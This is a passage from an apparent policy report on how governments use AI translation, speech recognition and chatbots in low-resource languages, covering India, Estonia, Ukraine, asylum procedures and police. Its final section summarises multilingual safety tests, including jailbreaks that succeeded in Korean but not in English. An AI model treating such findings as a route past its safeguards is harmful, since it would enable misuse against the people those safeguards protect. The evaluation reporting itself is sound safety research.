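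| Panjagutta station | Yes, nearly ten languages | One station, launch planned | December 2026 |

The language tools are much less widespread, and they started in English. If only routine use counts, English is further ahead than it appears in the table. American police had used Draft One for over 100,000 reports while the Indian systems were still pilots or had only just passed an evaluation.

The comparison is unfair, though, because some of the gap between 78 countries and a handful comes from the age of the technology. Feldstein's index stops in 2022, two years before Draft One came out. Companies had been exporting surveillance AI since at least 2008, while language models that could write a passable report were only a few years old. A fair comparison would count the countries that had face recognition two years after the first good commercial product, but that count can't be worked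 out from the published totals.

The order in which police adopted language tools is more informative. If language quality decided that order, police in Britain, Australia, France and Germany should have adopted them well before police in Beed. The available evidence doesn't show that they did, but it comes mostly from one American company and a few Indian press reports, so it could easily have missed European projects.

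Companies' home markets explain much of the pattern for both police cameras and report-writing software. Axon releases its new tools in the United States first. In China, according to Beraja and colleagues, companies that won contracts with public security agencies gained access to government data, such as street video, and became more likely to export. Police in each country had been good customers, which is partly why the cameras spread from China and the report-writing software from the United States.

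Ways of buying differ too. Draft One comes as an add-on to a system that many American police forces already have, so a force can adopt it without buying anything else new. Maharashtra set up its own company, and Beed's police built their system in-house. Cheap loans from an exporting country could also help a poor government buy cameras, though Beraja and his co-authors found that controlling for aid barely changed China's bias towards autocracies. (Aid isn't the same thing as export credit, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

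Laws on police data especially affect language tools, because these tools process what victims and suspects say. Some new American laws require police to keep the original AI draft of a report. Axon added a setting to Draft One that saves this draft, but offers it only to American agencies, so a force elsewhere with a similar law might not be able to use Draft One, even in English.

Maharashtra's example suggests that political will matters more than language. The state is also building tools that don't depend on Marathi, including models that predict crime trends, as NITI Aayog's *'MARVEL' Brings AI-Powered Crime Prediction to Maharashtra's Law Enforcement* describes. In November 2026 its chief minister announced that another system was in development, to cover investigations from first report to charge sheet, according to Prokerala's *Maha CM Fadnavis inaugurates high-tech facilities for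 Brihanmumbai Police Commissionerate* (2026). A government that wants AI in its police stations seems to pursue language-dependent and language-independent tools at the same time. This fits the capacity explanation. Staff shortages explain less here, because officials in Maharashtra and Axon's marketers in America both mention them.

### What police don't disclose

Both datasets leave out whatever police and companies keep secret. Feldstein used public sources, and Beraja and colleagues used company announcements and news reports. Beraja's team found more than five times as many deals as they had confirmed in the index's sources, which suggests how much a first search can miss. They found a price for only about 5% of the deals.

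Language tools are probably harder to count than cameras, because people can see a camera but can't see that a detective has used AI to search a suspect's messages. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore reflect what outsiders notice rather than what police use.

Outsiders often can't tell how a tool performs, even where police use it openly. In July 2025, EFF concluded that neither police chiefs nor independent researchers had a meaningful way to audit the use of Axon's Draft One. Axon has since added a setting that keeps original drafts, but it is off by default. Without the drafts, nobody can check how much officers correct, or whether they correct more when a witness spoke Spanish.

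## Do governments wait for good language tools or build their own?

Most of the governments examined here didn't wait for good tools in their own languages. India built its own and put them into public websites, apparently without publishing how accurate they are. Estonia started work on a national assistant in 2020, years before it planned a language model adapted to Estonian. Ukraine built its assistant on Google's Gemini, which already handled Ukrainian well, while a national model was still in development. The reverse explanation, that governments first decide to use AI and then pay for better language quality, fits India well, Estonia partly and Ukraine badly. Nearly all these systems give people information or fetch documents, and none is known to decide who gets a benefit.

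### Bhashini

Bhashini, which India launched in July 2022, is a set of language services that other government websites and apps can build in. It translates text, recognises speech, reads text aloud and converts words from one script to another. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office (PIB), it handles speech in 22 languages and text in 36, and has completed over four billion "inferences". An inference is one run of a model, and translating a single web page may take many, so the figure doesn't show how many people Bhashini has helped or in which languages.

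Bhashini's best-documented uses are for providing information. In 2025, a Bhashini chatbot gave directions in 11 languages at the Maha Kumbh, a huge Hindu pilgrimage festival. India's Parliament, which used to issue its papers only in Hindi or English, now publishes its daily agenda in 12 languages, according to IPU's *Parliament of India embraces linguistic diversity*. The national auditor began using a customised version of Bhashini for its reports in September 2026, with people overseeing the output, according to IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026). Other projects are less advanced. For example, IANS's *New govt initiative to boost multilingual access across public procurement ecosystem* (2026) reported that Bhashini signed an agreement in June 2026 to add languages to the government's procurement website.

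More is at stake on e-Shram, the labour ministry's portal for registering informal workers, because the ministry advises them to update their profiles "for continued benefits". In January 2025 the government used Bhashini to extend the portal from four languages to 22, according to PIB. But in e-Shram's *Bhashini Disclaimer*, the ministry warns users that they rely on the translations at their own risk and advises them to check the translations against the English original, which a bricklayer who reads only Telugu can't do. A government that was waiting for good quality wouldn't have launched on these terms, though a doubtful translation may still be better than none.

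The Delhi Legislative Assembly has been more careful. On 7 August 2026 its Speaker, Vijender Gupta, told members that the house had invited Bhashini's team to try live transcription and translation. According to the Assembly's *Bulletin Part-I* (2026), this was Bhashini's first such pilot in any Indian legislature. The Assembly will assess the system's performance, the quality of the transcripts and users' feedback before deciding on wider use. IANS's *Delhi Assembly begins trials of BHASHINI's AI powered live transcription* (2026) reported that Gupta also expected the developers to adapt the system to the Assembly's needs first.

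The results don't appear to be public. Recognising speech in the chamber is hard, since the bulletin for that day records slogans, an "uproar in the House" and the removal of five opposition members. But Delhi's debates are presumably mostly in Hindi, which Indian systems handle well, so a good result there wouldn't show that the system works in Telugu.

### How good are India's tools?

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the version of Bhashini that citizens use. But Indian research institutions contribute models to the platform, so tests of academic systems are a rough substitute. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 speech recognisers on unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages. The recognisers included Indic Conformer, an open model from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, and Sarvam Audio, from a private Indian company. The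 word error rates below don't count valid alternative spellings as mistakes.

| Language | Indic Conformer | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 8.2% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 33.9% |
| Odia | 14.4% | 14.0% | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| Telugu | 23.7% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 69.3% |
| Malayalam | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.7% | 97.0% |
| Bhojpuri | 35.4% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 49.0% |

Bhogale and colleagues treat 20% as a rough limit for practical use, and Indic Conformer exceeded it in six of the 15 languages. It did better than Gemini 3 Pro in only four: Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. Those are also the four languages in which the team used Indic Conformer to produce the first draft of the reference transcripts. Native speakers then corrected the drafts, and other annotators checked them six more times, but some of the model's own wording may have survived and improved its score.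 (Some of the researchers also helped to make Indic Conformer. Google's system may have had an advantage too, because the team used a smaller Gemini model to list the acceptable spellings.)

Averages for a language also hide big differences between places. District error rates ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Recognisers did especially badly with people who had moved away from their home region, and got 55% to 65% of words wrong for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu. Migrants like these are among the informal workers e-Shram is meant to reach.

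Indian academic translation systems came close to commercial ones but didn't beat them on average. *BaatCheet* (2026) tested nine systems on dialogue, using an automatic quality score (higher is better). From English into Telugu, Google Translate scored 0.839, the Indian system IndicTrans2 scored 0.830, and GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model, scored 0.826. Across five language pairs, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.837 and IndicTrans2 averaged 0.804.

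The government could publish scores like these for its own services. It has already helped fund research under Bhashini on a better automatic measure of translation into Indian languages, as the acknowledgements in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) show.

### What a government can pay for

The most basic investment is in text and recordings. Through BhashaDaan, Bhashini asks citizens to donate speech and writing in their languages. Its chief executive describes assembling the datasets as "stitching together by brute force", according to Kumar and Mukherjee. Collecting recordings may be easier than choosing and checking them, which seems to have taken most of the work when Bhogale and colleagues built their test. They gathered about 1,000 hours per language over the internet but kept only 536 hours in total.

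Volunteers also tend to come from some groups more than others, and bad data can do harm. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes how enthusiasts spent years filling the Greenlandic Wikipedia with gibberish from poor translation tools. Greenlandic has little other text online, so developers may well have trained models on that gibberish. Not every community wants better AI in its language. Some Roma fear that a model fluent in Romani would help police eavesdrop on them.

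Once a government has data, it can fine-tune an open model by training it further on that data. This can produce large gains cheaply. MWire Labs fine-tuned the small version of Whisper for Garo, a language of Meghalaya in north-east India. The word error rate fell from 383%, or nearly four errors for every word spoken, to under 10%, according to Vaani, an Indian Institute of Science speech project. However, the clips averaged only four seconds, and a long complaint over a bad phone line could be much harder.

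Fine-tuning can also make a language cheaper to process. The developers of Lapa, a Ukrainian model based on Google's open Gemma, replaced 80,000 of Gemma's 250,000 tokens with ones suited to Ukrainian. Lviv Polytechnic, whose researchers worked on Lapa, reports that it needs one and a half times fewer tokens for the same task. If that means two thirds as many, processing a document would cost about a third less. But a model adapted this way may get worse in other languages, and its makers still depend on a foreign company for the base model and have to redo the work when a better one comes out.

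Training a national model from scratch gives a government the most control, but it costs the most and the model becomes outdated just as fast. India is trying this with BharatGen, a state-backed family of models. IANS (2025) reported that BharatGen covered nine Indian languages in August 2025 and that the government promised 22 by June 2026.

### One question, through English and back

A government can avoid most of this work by translating each question into English, having a strong English system answer it, and translating the answer back. Officials then need to maintain only one set of rules and answers, and can add a language by adding a translator. But meaning can be lost at every step.

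Suppose a woman in Hyderabad phones a benefits line and asks in Telugu whether the pension of her *atta*, who lives with her, counts towards household income. In Telugu, *atta* can mean either a mother-in-law or a father's sister. Suppose also that the scheme counts a mother-in-law's pension but not an aunt's. (The scheme is invented, but the ambiguity is real.)

1. A speech recogniser turns the call into Telugu text. If the question has eleven words, Sarvam Audio would get about two of them wrong at its average error rate. For now, assume that it gets them all right.
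2. A translation model puts the question into English. English has no everyday word that covers both relatives, so the model has to choose, and it chooses "aunt".
3. An English language model looks up the rules and correctly answers that an aunt's pension doesn't count.
4. The translation model turns "aunt" back into *atta*, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply.

The woman hears her own word repeated back, has no reason to doubt the answer, and leaves her mother-in-law's pension off the form. An official checking the English log would see a sensible question and a correct answer. Only someone who knows Telugu could find the mistake, by comparing the log with the original call.

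Small error rates also add up. If each of the four steps preserved the meaning 95% of the time and they failed independently, the whole route would preserve it about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Nearly one caller in five could then get a wrong answer. Real failures aren't independent, since a noisy line can cause several at once, and a good model can sometimes guess what a garbled question meant. Manohar and colleagues note that a wrong technical term takes much more work to fix than a missing comma, but usually nobody is there to correct either one during a live call.

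A model that reads Telugu directly could flag the word as ambiguous and prompt the user to specify which relative the woman meant. It might also guess, but the guess would at least be based on her own words.

### Estonia and Ukraine

Estonia's government published its plan for Bürokratt, a network of chatbots for public services, in February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Bürokratt helps people find information and passes them to a human if it gets stuck, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by RIA, the state agency that runs it. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025) reports that 22 public-sector services were using it by March 2026. Its users include the tax board, the health insurance fund and the border police. Apolitical's *Bürokratt* found few published figures on results. Work on a language model adapted to Estonian was due to start only in 2026, according to GovInsider's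 *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its 'Siri of public services'*.

This order fits the reverse explanation, but Estonia was also paying for dictionaries and text collections long before it wanted a chatbot. Kayser-Bril puts the country's current spending on these resources at nearly €1 million a year, or roughly a euro per speaker. The EU is giving €53 million to Bürokratt and a project on shared government computing, according to the European Commission's *Bürokratt programme and national virtual assistant platform and ecosystem*. It isn't clear how that money is split between the two, but a tenth of it would cover more than five years of language resources. So for a rich country, language is probably not the main expense in building a government assistant.

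Ukraine bought a model that already handled Ukrainian well. Diia.AI, the assistant on the state's digital services platform, Diia, runs on Gemini Flash. In *A global case study from Google* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation credits the model with speed, a deep understanding of Ukrainian and strong data protection. A gateway removes personal data before anything reaches the model. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reported that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and ordered over 6,000 certificates. That is only about three certificates per hundred users, so most people were probably asking questions or trying it out. In May the ministry added residency certificates and payment of traffic fines, but it still called the assistant an open beta in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026).

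| Country | In use | On trial | Announced or in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Translated portals and parliamentary agendas | Delhi Assembly transcription | Multilingual procurement website |
| Estonia | Bürokratt, in 22 services | | Estonian-adapted language model |
| Ukraine | | Diia.AI, in open beta | National language model |

### Are national models symbols?

Ukraine chose a name for its national language model well before the model had a clear use. In March 2026, 136,090 people voted in the Diia app and chose Siaivo, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Siaivo* (2026). Razomua's *Syaivo* pointed out that there was still no public technical standard for using it in government services. The mobile operator Kyivstar is paying for the model and will hand it over to the state, according to Razomua's *National LLM in Spring 2026*. Like Lapa, it is adapted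 from Gemma, an American model made by Google.

Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that national language models are becoming attributes of statehood. States have long developed national languages as part of state-building, including by producing dictionaries and text collections. In January 2026 the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty". In 2022 Spain set aside €1 billion over five years for its languages, with the explicit aim of dominating AI services in Latin America. On this view, a government may want a national model even if its offices have no use for one.

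Ukrainian officials reject that description. Their stated aim is competitiveness rather than symbolic independence, according to Digital State's *Ukraine moves toward a sovereign AI model*, and the test is how the model ranks against other open models. But a high ranking doesn't show that a model can help someone in Kharkiv register a birth. The more convincing argument is that the developers promise to keep sensitive data inside Ukraine, which matters for health care and government, as Total Telecom's *Kyivstar, Google to build sovereign Ukrainian LLM* explains. Removing personal data, as Diia's gateway does, works for an income certificate, but a model can't summarise a medical file without that data.

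A national model can be both a symbol and a tool. It becomes a practical tool when public services depend on it, and in May 2026 Ukraine's main assistant still depended on Gemini.

### Do better commercial models make national ones unnecessary?

For written questions, the best commercial models have removed much of the need for governments to build their own tools, at least in languages with as much text as Ukrainian. Governments can rent these models, so waiting has worked out better than seemed likely in 2022.

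The argument is weaker for speech. Sarvam Audio beat Gemini 3 Pro in 13 of the 15 languages that Bhogale and colleagues tested, so specialised local work still produced better results, although a private company did it. The choice of supplier mattered even more, since a government that had bought GPT-4o Transcribe would have got Telugu transcripts with more than two thirds of the words wrong.

The Institute of the Estonian Language told a government advisory board in June 2026 that simpler and cheaper models often do worse in Estonian, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). But agencies that can't use the strongest models don't necessarily need a state-built model. For example, INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, has released a free Ukrainian model based on Gemma that runs on a local machine.

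The Estonian institute recommends that the state concentrate on supplying good training data. That seems a better use of a small budget than building a model, because data stays useful when models go out of date and can improve every developer's products. The institute also publishes a leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, which compares models in Estonian on six tests, so an agency can see how much performance it would lose by choosing a cheaper one. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) describes a separate set of tests built entirely from native Estonian sources rather than translated from English.

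### Advice and decisions

Government AI in low-resource languages mostly gives information. Adi Vaani, an Indian state platform, translates between Hindi or English and tribal languages such as Gondi, Santali and Mundari. It was still in beta when the government's Press Information Bureau described it, and one of its main uses was subtitling public announcements. Ukraine's Diia.AI goes further by issuing certificates, but it presumably takes the contents from state records, so the model only has to identify which document the person wants.

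There is no sign that any of these countries uses a language model to decide entitlements in a low-resource language. A model would have to meet a much higher standard to do that. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, points out that a model that can translate a sentence of Yoruba can't necessarily judge an insurance claim in Yoruba.

Software can decide benefits without a language model, by comparing records such as income, age and address. Like face recognition, it could therefore spread whether or not AI understands the local language. Language could still cause errors in some cases, for instance if two offices spell a Telugu name differently in English letters and the software treats one person as two.

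Information tools can also cost people money. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never apply. They then have no decision to appeal, as they usually would if an official had refused them, and the government may never learn that the translation was wrong.

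## What happens when a person and the state speak different languages?

A rich country that works in English or German may still use AI on people whose languages the AI handles badly. US immigration officials have used Google Translate with asylum seekers. Germany has used software to identify the language or dialect of tens of thousands of asylum seekers, though in the government's own tests it was right only 73% to 85% of the time. Officials often use these tools because human interpreters are scarce or expensive, which supports the shortage explanation. But quality still matters, and the German government says AI translates rare languages too badly to replace many interpreters yet.

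### Too few interpreters, or too little money

Cook County, which includes Chicago and has about five million people, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) attributes this partly to low pay and stress. Court interpreters in Northern California complain that federal courts pay far more, according to *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026).

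Part of the shortage is about money. Cook County could presumably hire more Spanish interpreters if it paid more, so buying software instead would be as much a budget decision as a response to scarcity. With a rare language, though, a court may not find anyone who speaks it on the day of a hearing, however much it offers.

Demand also changes faster than agencies can hire. Germany's asylum office (BAMF) spent €12.1 million on interpreters and translators in 2014, €87.1 million in 2016, €25.0 million in 2020 and €58.5 million in 2025, according to the federal government's answer to parliament (Bundesregierung, *Kosten für Sprachmittlung im Bundesministerium des Innern*, 2026). Training enough Dari interpreters for a sevenfold rise in two years would be very hard, and many of them would have had little work by 2020. An agency can use more or less software as demand changes.

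Germany's interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) makes a similar argument about migration officials in its June 2026 draft law on AI, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*. The ministry rules out hiring more staff because budgets are tight and skilled workers are scarce. The law would let migration offices train AI on applicants' data, though officials would still make every decision.

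Yet the same government doesn't expect AI to replace interpreters soon. In April 2026 members of parliament asked how much AI interpreting could save. The German government answered that large savings weren't possible yet because the quality was poor, especially in rare languages. Professional translators usually have to check the output. The Federal Police have been developing their own translation tool, Babelfisch, since 2025.

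This is unusually direct evidence for the quality explanation. Germany has the money and an urgent need, and its government names quality as the obstacle. (The question came from the AfD, an opposition party that wants AI to do more of this work, so the government may have had a political reason to play down the savings.)

### Asylum statements in the United States

American immigration officials used Google Translate despite machine translation's problems with rare languages, and border officers had CBP Translate, an app that runs on Google's translation service. Homeland Security had promised human translators to asylum seekers with limited English but didn't always provide them, according to *Faulty translations jeopardize asylum applications*, a summary of a 2023 Guardian report.

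In one case, an automated tool changed "I" to "we" in the written statement of a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan, a translator told Rest of World, a technology news site. A US agency denied her asylum claim because her written and oral accounts differed, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*. Newer models could still make this kind of mistake, since strong models in *M-GATE*'s round-trip tests most often went wrong on who had done what.

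It isn't clear who ran the tool. The database lists US Citizenship and Immigration Services as the user, but its entry relies on a single report. The translator belongs to Respond Crisis Translation, a network that helps refugees. The network's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* notes that both government contractors and aid organisations increasingly use such tools. If an aid worker produced the bad translation, the case shows that machine translation is dangerous but not that the state had adopted it.

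In 2023, Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported an estimate by another translator in the network that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. This is one person's estimate, and people may have come to the network because something had already gone wrong. Its translators also compete with the software. The errors are probably real, but these reports can't show how common they are or how often today's better models would make them.

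### American policy since 2025

Federal policy now encourages agencies to use machine translation. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that told agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In July the attorney general sent all federal agencies a memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), asking them to consider offering some services only in English, where the law allows, and to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" for people who don't speak English well.

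The attorney general presented this as a way to save money. The memo calls for accurate translation of anything "mission critical", with a note that the English version is authoritative. It doesn't explain how to check accuracy, and it makes no distinction between languages such as Spanish and Pashto. The government's guide to translation advises keeping a human translator involved, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025).

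The Justice Department promised to release new guidance for public comment within 180 days, or by January 2026. In July 2026, Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance on serving people with limited English, and its notice still referred to future Justice Department guidance, according to *DHS rescinded its Title VI language access guidance*, a blog post by the translation company Dynamic Language. The Civil Rights Act still applies. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the order and memo cover only federal agencies, so they don't change the duties of state and local bodies that receive federal money.

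The American policy is closer to the capacity explanation than to the shortage explanation. The government is choosing to cut back on human translation, for political and financial reasons, and is suggesting AI as a cheap way to cover some of what remains.

### Germany's dialect test

Since 2017, Germany's BAMF has also used DIAS, a dialect-recognition system, to help check where asylum seekers come from when they have no reliable identity papers. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains how it works. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical models of several dialects and gives each a probability, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. If the result doesn't fit the applicant's story, officials can ask more pointed questions at the interview.

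In 2016, before DIAS, German officials commissioned 1,405 language analyses, according to the Associated Press' *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017). In 2021 BAMF ran DIAS 15,052 times, at about €55 per test. The software therefore let the office test over ten times as many people, besides replacing scarce linguists.

The German federal government published the usage figures and accuracy rates below in August 2022, in *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*.

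| Language | Training recordings | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (five dialect groups) | 13,441 | About 85%, up from 80% before 2021 |
| Pashto | 5,404 | 77.7% |
| Farsi and Dari | 2,373 | 73.07% |

The languages with more recordings have higher rates. But BAMF stopped using DIAS for Pashto in April 2023 and kept it for Farsi and Dari, which had a lower rate. Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplied most of the recordings, told AlgorithmWatch that drawing clear lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he added that he was no expert on Persian languages (*The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*).

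A recognition rate of 85% can still mean that most of the people the software contradicts are telling the truth. In 2021, 22.5% of the reports on first-time applicants without passports didn't support what the applicants had told officials about their identity. Suppose that DIAS wrongly contradicts 15% of truthful applicants and correctly contradicts 85% of those who lie about their origin. If *p* is the share who lie, then

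0.15(1 − *p*) + 0.85*p* = 0.225

which gives a *p* of about 11%. Truthful people would then make up about 60% of those whom the software contradicted. This is only a rough calculation, because a misidentified dialect may still fit the country that the applicant named, and the software may do worse with people from border regions or people who have lived in several countries.

The results also vary a lot by nationality. In 2021 the software failed to support the claims of 4.5% of Moroccans, 30.9% of Syrians and 46.2% of Sudanese. For Yemenis, the share rose from 8.7% in 2021 to 72.2% in the first half of 2022. An increase in false claims is unlikely to explain such a large rise within months. The sample may be tiny, since 13 people out of 18 would give 72.2%. DIAS also has no separate model for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic, so it must place those speakers in one of its five broad groups.

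The German government rejects the idea that DIAS has an error rate, because it treats each result as a hint rather than proof. But dialect is often one of the few clues to where an applicant comes from, as Verfassungsblog notes, so even a hint could have a large influence. A German university evaluated the system in 2024, but as of June 2026 nobody had published the results.

Germany thus relies on AI to test dialects but doubts that it can interpret at interviews. One possible reason is that a garbled interview immediately makes an official's work harder, while a wrong dialect result mostly harms the applicant.

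### How two small errors add up

A machine interpreter's errors would build up from step to step, as in the Telugu benefits call. A German asylum decision rests on the interview and its written record, as opposition MPs point out in the Bundesregierung's *Fragen zum Einsatz von Dolmetscherinnen und Dolmetschern* (2024), so a mistake in the record can matter more than one in conversation.

Suppose an asylum seeker makes 50 statements. A speech recogniser transcribes them, and a translation model translates the transcript. Each system preserves the meaning of 95% of the statements it handles, and the two fail independently. The chance that a statement keeps its meaning through both steps is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so about 5 of the 50 statements would change meaning.

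Five altered statements may do no harm if they are about the weather. But if five of the 50 statements decide the case, such as those about who made a threat and when, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will be altered (1 − 0.9025⁵).

Officials often compare two accounts of the same events, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the applicant repeats all 50 statements at a second interview, and the software makes new mistakes. Each statement has a probability of about 0.81 of coming through intact both times, so about nine would appear to conflict even though the applicant had told the same story twice. In its draft law, Germany's interior ministry wants AI to point out contradictory information to officials. If the interviews had also been machine-translated, the AI could flag contradictions created by translation errors.

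Real errors would cluster, so most applicants might have only one or two altered statements while a few, perhaps those with a strong accent, have fifteen. An average accuracy of 90% would not show that the system had failed those few applicants.

### Police, emergency calls and tribunals

For emergency calls, the alternative to machine translation may be no interpreter at all. A control centre in Bayreuth, Bavaria, has used AI since October 2024 to translate emergency calls into German, according to Euro Security's *AI-supported emergency call handling in Bayreuth/Kulmbach* (2025). A dispatcher can't wait an hour for an interpreter when a caller is reporting a fire, and even a rough translation may reveal the address.

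Germany's association of interpreters and translators (BDÜ) says that, as far as it knows, people have no legal right to an interpreter when they deal with the Federal Police outside criminal and asylum cases. The association is lobbying for such a right, and its register entry lists the proposal as *Rechtsanspruch auf Dolmetsch- und Übersetzungsleistung bei der Bundespolizei verankern* (2026). During a police check, a phone app could help a traveller who would otherwise rely on gestures, but it becomes much riskier once the officer asks questions that could lead to an arrest.

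The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by an interpreter, collects cases where machine translation failed. In one, police arrested a man after software translated his greeting as a threat. In another, a court threw out evidence because a machine had failed to convey the meaning of an officer's question. These cases don't show how often such errors happen, and a similar list could be made for human interpreters. The second case does show that courts can catch a bad translation when a lawyer challenges it, but a traveller whom officers turn away at a border may never get the chance to challenge one.

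Witnesses can also bring AI into a hearing even if the state hasn't deployed it. In October 2026 a British asylum judge noticed that a witness's letter ended with an odd sentence offering to adapt the text to a formal affidavit. The witness said he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the versions. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, reports that nobody argued the letter deserved less weight because of the translation.

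This happened in the same tribunal chamber where the Ministry of Justice is piloting live transcription in English. A court can therefore test its own AI carefully in the language AI handles best, while relying on evidence translated with whatever tool a witness used. Counts of official deployments leave out witnesses' tools. Conditions in this case were also fairly good, because Arabic has a lot of data and the witness's daughter could check the translation. A Pashto speaker with no English-speaking relative couldn't check it that way.

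### Courts that work in a colonial language

In many former colonies, such as Kenya, most people in court may speak a different language from the one the state uses. Senegal's official language is French, but many Senegalese speak Wolof.

A court like this can use AI to transcribe the interpreter's English or French and leave the witness's Dholuo or Wolof to the interpreter. If the interpreter makes a mistake, an accurate transcript will preserve it, and an appeal judge could find it only by checking a recording of the witness.

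Replacing the interpreter would be much harder. *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) describes a test of 517 African languages in which models scored among their lowest in Wolof, Hausa and Kinyarwanda for reasoning, writing and classifying text. Models have improved since then. But speech recognisers do well in Kinyarwanda, so a system could write down a Rwandan witness's words almost perfectly and still misunderstand them.

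Kenya's courts probably need interpreters more than Chicago's do, because so many Kenyan hearings require one. Yet they started using AI for transcription in their working languages. If shortages alone decided which tasks courts gave to AI, Kenya's might have started with interpreting. This suggests that AI's quality influences which task comes first, even where courts use AI because they are short of staff.

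### Is a machine better than waiting?

The best argument for machine interpreting is that a person often can't get a good human interpreter right away. Defendants in Chicago wait for one, and a defendant in jail may reasonably prefer a mediocre translation today to a good one next month. Human interpreters also make mistakes, get tired or speak a different dialect from the applicant. *Translation during interviews* (2026) reports that BAMF told Tünews international that officials may stop an interview and consult another interpreter if there are problems, but this helps only if somebody notices them. A machine can at least save every input and output for a later check.

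According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, even fluent AI translations in low-resource languages can contain mistakes that people who don't speak the language can't detect, and AI may miss distress, confusion or hesitation. These failures can matter a great deal when someone is describing torture. A good human interpreter can stop and ask which of two meanings the speaker intended, but once a cheap tool is available, a court may stop looking for one.

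Machine interpreting therefore seems easiest to justify for short, urgent exchanges where people can correct mistakes later, such as an emergency call or a question about an appointment. It is much harder to justify for an asylum interview, where an error can affect every later appeal. The case for using it there is stronger if the applicant would otherwise spend months in detention waiting for an interpreter.

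A fair test would compare the machine with the interpreters an agency can get, rather than with a perfect translation. Both would handle the same kind of interviews, in the same dialects and with the same background noise. Bilingual assessors who didn't know which was which would count the statements that changed meaning, giving more weight to dates, names and who did what. The test would also have to let both the machine and the interpreter ask for clarification, which is one of an interpreter's main tasks. It would need to report results separately for each language and record how long each person had waited. Neither the German government, when it called AI's quality poor, nor the US attorney general, when recommending machine translation, cited a comparison like this.

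Such a test needn't be very large. An agency would need about 430 statements from each side, or nine interviews of 50 statements, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 5% of statements were altered on one side and 10% on the other. Errors cluster by speaker, so about 50 interviews per side in each language would be more realistic. BAMF, which spent €58.5 million on interpreters and translators in 2025, could probably afford that for Arabic, Dari and Pashto. The hardest part might be finding enough qualified Pashto speakers to mark the results.

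## Do safety results in English hold in other languages?

Safety results in English hold fairly well in other languages for the strongest commercial models, but poorly for the small models that an agency might run on its own computers. Some models are less safe in English than in any other language tested. Outside English, a model can look safe because it didn't understand the request, so a test that counts only harmful answers can be misleading.

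Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models' safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages (described in Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*). Newer tests have had more mixed results. Most of these tests send a model harmful requests and measure how often it refuses (the refusal rate) or how often its answers would help someone do harm.

### A joint test by government institutes

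In January 2026, AI safety institutes and similar offices from nine governments, including those of Singapore, Japan and Kenya, published a joint test of two older open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B (Vij, Chua et al., 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They translated over 6,000 prompts and tested the models in ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its rules. Human graders marked an answer acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm.

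Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though the institutes don't reveal which model is which. Results were weaker on jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. The Korean team found 127 jailbreak attempts that had different results in English and Korean, and 98 of those worked only in Korean. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

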